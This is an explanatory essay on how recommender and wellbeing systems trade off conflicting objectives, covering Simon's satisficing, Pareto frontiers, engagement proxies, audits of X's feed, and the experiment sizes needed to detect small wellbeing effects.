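# Satisficing and optimising when objectives conflict in recommender and wellbeing systems

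## What it means for a system to settle for good enough

A recommender system is software that picks items for each person from a collection too large to look through. Video and music services, news apps, online shops and social networks all use recommenders, usually without a typed query. These systems serve several objectives at once. The company behind a video service needs people to watch and keep subscribing, while viewers want entertainment, perhaps to learn something, and enough sleep. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) counts users, content producers, platforms and even non-users among those with a stake.

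When objectives conflict, a designer can optimise or satisfice. Optimising means choosing a measure, which may combine several objectives, and taking the option that scores highest on it. Satisficing (a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice") means setting an acceptable level, or threshold, for each objective and choosing an option that meets them all, without seeking the best.

### How a recommender chooses

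Suppose a viewer finishes an episode at 11.40 on a weeknight. (The numbers that follow are invented.) The software can't examine millions of videos before the next screen appears, so it first uses a fast, rough filter to retrieve a few hundred candidates, based on what this viewer has watched and what people with similar histories went on to watch.

A statistical model then predicts how the viewer would react to each candidate. For a 50-minute true-crime episode, it predicts a 70% chance that the viewer starts watching and, if so, 40 minutes of viewing. For a ten-minute science clip, the predictions are 80% and nine minutes. A formula turns these predictions into one score per item. If the score is expected watch time, the episode gets 0.7 × 40 = 28 minutes and the clip gets 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 minutes. The software ranks the candidates by score, and the episode starts to play.

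In the last step, the system learns from the response. The viewer watches to the end, finishing at half past midnight. The system logs 50 minutes of watch time, more than the model predicted, and the next update raises the model's estimates for similar videos at similar hours. In the morning the viewer is tired and wishes they had gone to bed, but the log doesn't record this.

Watch time here is a proxy for enjoyment, which is harder to measure. It might have been a decent proxy on a Saturday afternoon. If the system had shown the clip instead, the operator would have lost about 21 minutes of expected viewing and the viewer would probably have avoided a bad morning, but the formula doesn't account for that benefit to the viewer.

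Stray and colleagues describe a similar conflict over a longer period, in which entertaining content may satisfy people now but informative content may do them more good later. They also ask whether a platform should override a user's stated wish to see dieting videos if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder and research links such videos to bad outcomes for people with one. Respect for the user's control and concern for their health lead to different answers, and more accurate predictions would not resolve that conflict.

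Wellbeing systems follow much the same steps. An app chooses among suggestions such as a walk, a recipe or a break from the screen by predicting which one the user will follow, then records what happens. Chat assistants, which people consult about sleep, work and relationships, write a reply instead of picking one from a catalogue. But developers train them partly on scores for earlier replies, so it still matters which replies score well. If an operator judges a meditation app by how many days in a row people open it, a user who feels better and stops needing it counts as a loss.

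### Simon's procedure

The idea of satisficing comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) objected to the textbook "economic man", who knows his options, can compute what follows from each, and ranks all the results consistently. Simon saw no evidence that people make these computations, or could make them, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a procedure that people could carry out, and suggested in passing that it might also help in designing computers.

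One of Simon's examples is a house sale in which the seller must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller has a price in mind, say $15,000, treats every offer as either satisfactory or not, and accepts the first satisfactory one. Simon called this threshold an "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychologists. It changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. A persistent seller may instead keep the same threshold and look for more buyers.

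A yes-or-no test treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally acceptable, though the seller would surely prefer $25,000. Simon defended the test on two grounds. The seller may never have both offers at once, and if money beyond a certain point adds little to his satisfaction, the test is a fair approximation of what he wants.

Most choices involve several goals, and Simon gave each its own threshold. Someone comparing two jobs looks at salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. Write $V_i$ for what an option delivers on goal $i$, and $k_i$ for the threshold on that goal. The option is satisfactory if

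$$V_i \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Under a strict satisficing rule, a high salary cannot make up for an unbearable climate. The rule also accepts an option only if every possible outcome is satisfactory. A service with millions of users could never meet that standard, since some users will always do badly. Its designers have to apply thresholds to averages, or to the proportion of users who do badly.

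The 1955 paper has no name for the procedure. As Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, recount in their survey of the literature, Simon introduced the word in a 1956 paper about a much simpler chooser, an organism with very limited cognitive capabilities that could still keep itself alive by satisficing, provided that its strategy suited its surroundings. They condense the basic model into three steps:

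1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If nothing does within a fixed period, change the level by a particular amount and go back to searching.

Used-car dealers come close to satisficing when they set prices. In a study of an online market that Artinger and colleagues describe, nearly all dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. The procedure was simple, but dealers adjusted it to local competition, waiting less before each cut when they had more competitors nearby.

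### Why not look for the best?

Part of Simon's case rests on limited information. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he worked out the best threshold for a house seller who knows the odds. The seller should accept an offer only if it beats what he can expect to get by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one offer arrives each day, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must sell by the third day. On day three he takes any offer, which brings $15,000 on average, so on day two he should accept only offers above $15,000. Half of all offers exceed that, and those average $17,500, so a seller who reaches day two can expect (17,500 + 15,000) / 2 = $16,250, which is the right threshold for day one. This calculation depends on the distribution of offers, which a real seller rarely knows. Simon expected him to start with a high threshold and adjust it as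 offers came in.

Optimising can also require too much computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. When he searched only for a sequence of moves that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of two test positions.

Some goals also have no common unit of measurement. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) traced his interest in the subject to a field study of playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and appeared to agree on what they were for, yet argued continually over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, the managers should have balanced the marginal returns on the two, but they couldn't because nobody had a measure of return that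 covered both. One manager thought of a playground as a green space in a gray city, and the other as a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

Limited computation is the weakest reason for a recommender to settle for good enough, because software can easily sort a few hundred scores once it has them. Limited information is a stronger reason, since a video service can measure minutes watched almost perfectly but can hardly measure next-morning regret. Another strong reason is that there is no agreed way to weigh an hour of viewing against an hour of lost sleep.

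A designer can set a rate for trading one objective against another and then optimise. Simon described a choice between finding the optimum for a simplified world and finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and held that neither approach is better in general. Ranking by watch time takes the first approach, and its simplified world leaves out how watching affects the viewer's next morning.

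### Three meanings, and the Pareto frontier

The word has spread a long way since 1956, and Artinger and colleagues call the current understanding of it fragmented. In its broadest use it covers any decision method that does not optimise, which is too loose to design anything with. Three narrower uses matter for recommenders, and they can pick different winners from the same list. Take five candidate strategies, meaning five complete versions of a video service's ranking system, with invented results:

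| Strategy | Minutes watched per user per day | Users who next day call the time well spent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50% |
| B | 52 | 64% |
| C | 45 | 70% |
| D | 44 | 60% |
| E | 30 | 74% |

Strategy D is a poor choice however one weighs minutes against approval, because B and C both beat it on both measures. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier, here A, B, C and E. Moving along the frontier improves one objective only by worsening the other. On a chart with minutes on the horizontal axis and approval on the vertical axis, the frontier slopes down from E at the upper left to A at the lower right, and D lies below it.

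We can use dominance to rule options out without deciding how many minutes a given gain in approval is worth, but we cannot use it to choose between B and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the economist Reinhard Selten's approach to this problem. He kept the goals separate, compared options by dominance, and gave each goal an aspiration level that rises or falls depending on what turns out to be feasible.

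Now set thresholds of 40 minutes and 60%. B, C and D pass.

**Stopping at the first acceptable option** is Simon's original sense of satisficing. A team that tries the strategies one at a time, starting with D, stops there because D meets both thresholds. It avoids running four more experiments but never finds out that B would have done better on both counts. This sense fits development teams better than ranking software, because results from live experiments tend to arrive one after another, whereas the software scores its candidates together.

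Stopping early is sometimes the best strategy. In the "secretary problem", an employer sees applicants in random order, can only rank them against those already seen, and cannot call anyone back. Artinger and colleagues point out that a satisficing strategy gives the employer the best chance of hiring the best applicant. The employer passes over the first 37%, then hires the first person who is better than all of them.

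In machine learning, satisficing often means **optimising one objective subject to thresholds on the others**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, whose designers maximise accuracy and require only acceptable false positive rates, coverage and running time. In the table above, maximising minutes subject to at least 60% approval gives B. A designer using this method needs results for all five strategies. The designer also has to choose which objective to maximise, and that choice can matter more than the exact thresholds. For example, maximising approval subject to at least 40 minutes gives C.

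**Limiting how hard the system pursues a proxy** is a response to doubt about the measure itself. The highest watch-time figures, for example, may come from midnight autoplay rather than enjoyment. The designer therefore picks at random among the three strategies with the most minutes (A, B and C) instead of taking the top one. This method needs no second measure, which is useful when no good one exists. However, it does not guarantee any level of approval, and it picks A one time in three.

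A team can recast satisficing thresholds as optimisation by giving an option a score of 1 if it meets them all and 0 if it doesn't, then maximising the score. The algebra is correct, but a team that describes its system as satisficing still needs to tell reviewers which measurements it collected, when it stopped looking, and how far it trusted its main measure.

### Satisficing users

A user may also satisfice, whether or not the system does. An optimising feed can serve someone who taps the first thing that looks decent. The ranking formula probably has the most influence in that case, since the person watches whatever it puts on top. Someone determined to find the best film of the evening may scroll past forty titles however the designer built the list.

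People choose this way in experiments. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) paid participants the value of the option they chose, made them work out each value from a set of numbers, and had them indicate their current favourite throughout. Artinger and colleagues report that participants moved from lower-value to higher-value options as they searched, and stopped when they found one above their aspiration level.

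*Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) treats the difference between maximisers and satisficers as a personality trait. Its 13-item Maximization Scale measures how strongly a person wants the best. Across seven samples, people with higher scores reported less happiness, optimism, self-esteem and life satisfaction, and more depression, perfectionism and regret. In further studies, maximisers were less satisfied with their purchases, more inclined to compare themselves with others, and hurt more by comparison with people who were doing better. They were also more sensitive to regret and less satisfied in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses.

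Schwartz and colleagues suggest that maximisers can feel worse off as their options increase, which is relevant to how many options a service shows. This isn't a reason to make the software itself satisfice, because a ranking algorithm doesn't feel regret. The correlations also don't establish that maximising makes people unhappy, since unhappy people may simply second-guess their choices more.

The evidence that maximisers are unhappy depends on a disputed questionnaire. Other psychologists built a replacement that they considered more reliable and valid, and concluded that the unhappy maximiser may be a product of poor measurement. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, a later review, defines the trait as the goal of making the best choice. By that definition, someone who wants the best film and finds it in two minutes is a maximiser, while someone who agonises for an hour over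 several adequate films without needing the best is not. A scale that combines wanting the best with difficulty deciding could make high standards appear to cause unhappiness that actually comes from indecision. In that case, a designer who shortens the list to spare maximisers would be helping indecisive people instead, and might annoy everyone who was happy to keep looking.

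## Naming the objectives and measuring wellbeing

Watch time has the same fault as a questionnaire that mixes high standards with indecision. It rises when people enjoy a video, and it also rises when they find it hard to stop. Before a team weighs one objective against another, it needs to know what each of its numbers stands for. That takes four steps:

1. List the objectives, and write down whom each one serves.
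2. Choose a proxy for each objective.
3. Record how long each proxy takes to arrive and what makes it noisy.
4. Where two objectives seem to conflict, test whether the goals conflict or only the proxies.

For the video service with the tired viewer, the first three steps might produce this:

| Objective | Whom it serves | Proxy | Delay | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep subscribing | The company | Days of use over the next three months | Three months | Prices, rivals and the season also affect it |
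| Enjoyment | Viewers | Answers to "was this video worth your time?" | Seconds | Few people answer |
| Enough sleep | Viewers | A weekly survey question | A week | Faulty memory, and many other causes |
| Reliable information | Viewers and the public | A classifier's accuracy score | None | The classifier's mistakes, and its trainers' opinions |
| An audience for new producers | Producers | Small channels' share of views | A day | Fake views |

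The first column omits watch time because hardly anyone wants it for its own sake. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to get more of it. But software can't rank posts by a goal that broad. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that the aim of keeping users entertained doesn't determine which post to show someone at a given moment. Early systems used ratings to make that choice. Partnership on AI's *Beyond engagement* recounts that designers turned to clicks and purchases because people wouldn't rate everything they read or watched.

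The delay column matters because it limits what a team can do with a proxy. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a one-day workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. (A journal version followed in 2025.) They separate four things people can mean when they say that a platform "maximises" something:

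- a goal for the whole company, such as daily active users
- a team's goal over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout group that never receives the new features
- a result that decides whether to launch a change, usually after one or two weeks
- a term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted chance of a click.

A two-week launch test is too short to measure three-month retention, but the team can use retention data later to check whether the measures it used in launch tests moved in the same direction.

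The fourth step often comes down to waiting longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was growing relative to a holdout group. Facebook did roughly the reverse, removing some quality scores from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, and after two years they were less active than everyone else. In both cases a two-week test would have suggested that quality was bad for business, when the conflict was only between quality and *early* engagement. (These accounts come from an executive's recollections, leaked documents and a journalist's book, so outsiders can't check the details.)

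A team can also change the proxy it uses for an objective. If a change to the system lowers watch time but not the share of viewers who call their time well spent, it may not have reduced enjoyment at all. Some conflicts remain whichever proxy the team uses, such as the one between watching a drama late at night and getting up at six.

### Why people watch what they don't want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. Their model puts the operator of a recommender in the host's position, sincerely wanting users to be happy but seeing only what they do.

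Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees items one at a time. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". If it does, the user carries on without thinking about leaving. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

The reflective self gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item while it stays interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. With every item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing, such as sleeping.

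A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each brings a net gain of $\bar v - W$. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep going for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. Those bring no value and still cost $W$ each. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net value to the user $S$ are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

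If the expected net value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Take invented values of $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.3$ and, to begin with, $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0$:

| Version of the feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 3.9 |
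| More moreish content | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The operator sees sessions grow from 10 items to 13 in both the second and third rows. Users gain in one case and lose everything they were getting from the service in the other, but the operator can't distinguish the two by session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. Slightly above that level the user quits, so a heavy user can become a non-user with no decline in between.

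Moreishness isn't always bad, because videos that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too. Suppose $\bar v = 1.3 + 0.4p$. Net value then rises until $p = 0.5$, where sessions last 11 items and the user gains 4.0, more than at the starting point. As $p$ increases further, sessions keep getting longer but net value falls, reaching zero at about 16.5 items. Engagement is therefore a good proxy for net value only up to 11 items, and the session data don't show where that turning point is.

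The model is theoretical, and it relies on the contestable assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. But someone who stays up for one more episode and complains about it at breakfast may still have had a good evening. The model also assumes that users can predict how much value they get from an average visit.

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,000 smartphone screenshots, participants regretted viewing recommended content and comment threads the most, content from accounts they subscribed to somewhat less, and messaging and searching less still. People usually choose to message or search, but they see recommendations without asking for them.

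### Two audits of X

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an engagement-ranked feed gives people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, before it became X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

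Overall they preferred the engagement-ranked tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of an answer from the average, and researchers use it to compare effects across different scales.) For political tweets the preference ran the other way, at −0.18. The ranking also changed what people saw and how they felt:

| Engagement ranking compared with latest tweets | Difference (standard deviations) |
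|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side in the tweet | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Milli and colleagues predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because they expected a platform tuned for retention to avoid upsetting people. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported feeling angrier.

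The researchers then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, most of this bias went away. So asking people what they want replaces one measurement problem with a smaller one, at least in this sample. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and twenty tweets are a small pool to choose from.

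Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active American users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed and in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects and ranks.

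The researchers compared rankings of values using a correlation that runs from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). People's own values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so they had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. But their values correlated at −0.150 with the values the algorithm was more likely to promote from those posts. The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037).

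Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people did during the following day:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People repost what they agree with but often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that in code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. They suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns from the replies and shows more such posts.

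There is much less evidence for the loop than for the mismatch. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The researchers call for a causal test. How people rank their values may also be a poor measure of what they want in a feed. A person who ranks caring above everything else may not want a feed full of it, and someone may find it worthwhile to argue with a stranger about tax. Milli and colleagues asked about the tweets themselves, which is closer to what a designer needs to know.

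The table of replies and reposts is probably the most useful result for a designer. "Engagement" covers actions that relate differently to users' values, so part of the apparent conflict between engagement and those values may come from the choice of which action to count.

### What to measure instead

Ranking by engagement keeps people coming back. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on a mostly chronological feed for months or years spent much less time on the service and returned less often. The public figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected mostly cover time and views. When researchers moved users to chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. These comparisons slightly overstate the effect of ranking by engagement,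 because the normal feeds also used quality scores and other terms. They also measure effects only on viewers, not on the people who post.

The case for other measures is that adding them to engagement can do better than engagement alone.

**Quality scores** rate an item regardless of who sees it, for example as spam, clickbait or expert advice. Paid raters assign some of the scores, and fixed rules or classifiers trained on human labels produce the rest. Many workshop participants had found that items with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, especially posts about politics and health and posts that spread through long chains of sharing. Most thought that giving quality some weight improved long-term retention.

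Chronological feeds don't solve the quality problem. In the 2020 experiment, they raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because switching off the ranking also switched off its quality scores.

The weakness of a quality score is that somebody has to decide what quality is. One way to avoid this is to look at who engages with a post. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that attracted people from across the political spectrum tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

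**Item-level surveys** ask a user about one post or video, with questions such as "is this post worth your time?" The platform surveys a random sample of people, so a small group of heavy users doesn't dominate the answers as it does likes and comments. The platform then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls using surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive", and a workshop on alternatives to engagement probably attracted the platforms most interested in such alternatives.

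One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation in those answers (0.2 squared). This is too weak to predict whether one viewer will like one video, but it can shift the average across billions of choices. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

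Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People give different answers to "does this post make you angry?" and "would this post make people angry?" They also tend to pick 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale on which four of the five options are favourable, from "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". A platform can exploit this by testing wordings until an innocent-looking question produces answers that justify a decision it has already made.

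Companies want **retention**, but it takes a long time to measure and has many causes, so teams look for earlier signals that predict it. Participants at the workshop thought that effortful actions such as bookmarking, following someone or writing a long comment predicted it best. Pinterest uses people's return visits to what interested them before, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that ranking with this signal improved retention in an experiment on 24 million users. Given what Epstein and colleagues found about replies, long comments may predict retention but be a poor sign that people are seeing what they value.

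*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study, collected 63,708 survey answers from users in 18 countries. Right after a recommended video, it asked them how likely they were to return to the app for "more posts like this". A model that used past behaviour to predict whether someone would return the next day was right 78% of the time, and adding the person's answer raised this to 83%. Answers to "was this video worth your time?", collected from a separate sample, did not improve the prediction.

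Few people ever see the survey, so the team trained a model to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" for a given video. The ranking formula uses that estimate only when it is fairly extreme:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

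where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings that the team tunes. Videos in the middle keep their old score, because the estimate isn't reliable enough there to justify moving them.

In a 14-day A/B test, reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%, and people skipped slightly fewer videos. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. The results table labels the changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but only a percentage makes sense for a count of sessions. If people open the app 20 times in a fortnight, a 0.030% increase is one extra visit for every 167 users. That may be worth having at Meta's size, but it is a very small gain from a signal that had improved prediction so clearly. The drop in complaints is better evidence that users were seeing things they liked.

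Even an effect on retention a hundred times larger wouldn't show that people were better off. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users come back whenever a visit is worth more than nothing, so someone who gains 0.1 from each session returns just as surely as someone who gains 3.9. People also return when $W$ is low, so a lonely person with nothing else to do in the evening is easy to retain. People who leave because they no longer need a service, like the meditation app's user who felt better, lower its retention.

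### Small effects need large experiments

Surveys are the obvious way to measure wellbeing, but ranking changes hardly affect the answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even substantial changes usually shift broad measures such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, then surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing between those with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general wellbeing didn't change.

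Experiments that take people off social media suggest how large its effects on wellbeing could be. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants' self-reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they still used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

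*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports a much larger pair of experiments, with roughly 35,000 users before the 2020 election. They compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. The longer break improved scores on a combined index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

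On a life-satisfaction question scored from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2 points, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations is only 0.12 points, as if 12 people in every 100 moved up by one point and nobody else changed. If leaving Facebook altogether does no more than that, a better ranking formula will probably do less.

A team can work out in advance how many people it needs. For an experiment with two equal groups, the number of users in each is

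$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real effect. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting an effect of size $d$ if there is one.

| True effect (standard deviations) | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 1,900 |
| 0.06 | about 4,400 |
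| 0.03 | about 17,400 |
| 0.006 | about 436,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of users needed to detect it. The last row shows how many users a team would need if its new ranking had a tenth of the benefit of leaving Facebook.

If one user in fifty completes the survey, getting 17,400 answers in each group requires inviting 870,000 people per group. Asking everyone the same question before the experiment reduces the number of answers needed. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required number roughly in half, because much of the noise comes from stable differences between people. A wellbeing app with 5,000 users could then detect an effect of about 0.06 but not one of 0.03, so a finding of "no significant effect on wellbeing" from such an app would mean very little.

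Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding from null results, even in large samples, that platforms have no effect on wellbeing, because an experiment changes the feed for some users but not for the people around them. If a ranking formula rewards angry posts, people learn to write them, and users in both the treatment and control groups then read them.

### Who is behind the average

A small average can also come from a large effect on a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that autoplay lowers wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations for the tenth of users who find it hardest to stop, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.03, and a test on all users needs 17,400 people in each group, while a test on only the affected tenth needs about 175. If the team has to recruit from the general population to find them, it still needs only 1,750 people in each group.

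The saving depends on knowing which users to look at. Some of the platforms at the workshop often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users, while others thought such differences were rare. Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 accounted for most of the benefit from leaving Facebook, and women under 25 for most of the benefit from leaving Instagram. They rightly reported these results as exploratory, because a team that checks twenty groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if there is no real effect in any of them. A team should therefore name the groups it is worried about before it looks at the data.

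Exposure is often a better guide to who is at risk than age or sex, as with dieting videos and eating disorders. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than the average across all users. This measure tracks harm more closely, and it doesn't require the platform to guess at anyone's medical history.

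All of these wellbeing figures depend on people reporting accurately on themselves. People who have given up Facebook know that they have and may expect to feel better, which could affect their answers. Users may also misjudge how a feed affects them. Participants in the study by Epstein and colleagues thought that X's algorithm promoted values mildly in line with their own (a correlation of 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats), but the measured correlations were negative for both groups. Behavioural data and classifiers also have gaps. A classifier can miss harassment that is obvious to the victim because it lacks the history between the two people.

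Surveys work best when they ask about something closely tied to what the ranking can change. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", explaining that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but could hardly raise general wellbeing. If the late-night viewer were asked about life satisfaction, the answer would reflect work, money, health and the weather as well as the videos. The team could instead ask how many nights this week the viewer stayed up watching later than they meant to, which the team has some chance of changing.

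## Combining the objectives with weights or with thresholds

A team that measures both minutes watched and survey answers about late nights still has to combine the two measures to make a choice. It can maximise a weighted sum of them, or require an acceptable level of one and maximise the other.

Researchers in this area call a candidate strategy a "policy" and write it as $\pi$. As in Simon's rule, let $V_i(\pi)$ be what the policy delivers on objective $i$. The first method gives each objective a positive weight $w_i$ and picks the policy with the highest total:

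$$\max_\pi \; w_1V_1(\pi) + w_2V_2(\pi) + \dots + w_nV_n(\pi).$$

The second method, constrained optimisation, maximises one objective and sets a threshold $k_i$ for each of the others:

$$\max_\pi \; V_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge k_i \;\text{ for } i = 2, \dots, n.$$

A designer can also combine weights and thresholds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a way of training language models in which developers optimise some objectives and set minimum levels for the rest.

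Large social feeds use weighted sums to score individual posts. X released new ranking code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). As X documents it, the code predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, then scores the post with a weighted sum of those probabilities. The 27-to-1 ratio between replies and likes in Twitter's 2023 code is the ratio of two such weights. The older formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this as a welcome feature because it let people improve their own feeds with a little effort.

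### Four policies

The same arithmetic applies to whole policies. Suppose a video service has tested four, with these invented results (the letters start afresh here):

| Policy | Minutes per user per day | Sessions that users call worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40% |
| B | 50 | 53% |
| C | 40 | 70% |
| D | 45 | 45% |

B dominates D, with five more minutes and eight more percentage points. A, B and C form the Pareto frontier.

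If each minute per user per day has a weight of 1 and each percentage point of worthwhile sessions has a weight of $w$, a $w$ of 0.6 means the team would give up 0.6 minutes per user per day for one more percentage point.

| $w$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 | 58.5 | A |
| 0.6 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 72.0 | A |
| 0.7 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 89.0 | 76.5 | C |
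| 1.0 | 100.0 | 103.0 | 110.0 | 90.0 | C |

B doesn't rank first for any value of $w$. It ranks above A only if its 13 extra points outweigh ten minutes, which requires $w$ to be above 0.77. It ranks above C only if its ten extra minutes outweigh 17 points, which requires $w$ to be below 0.59.

On a chart, the straight line from A to C passes through 50 minutes and 55%, and B, at 53%, lies just below it. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight edge in from the upper right until it touches a policy. The edge always touches A or C before it reaches a point below the line between them, which is why B never has the highest weighted sum. If B had scored 56%, it would have been above the line and would have had the highest sum for any $w$ between 0.63 and 0.71.

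A team that tunes $w$ by trial and error would see the service jump from A to C at about 0.67. It might conclude that no compromise exists, even though it has already tested B.

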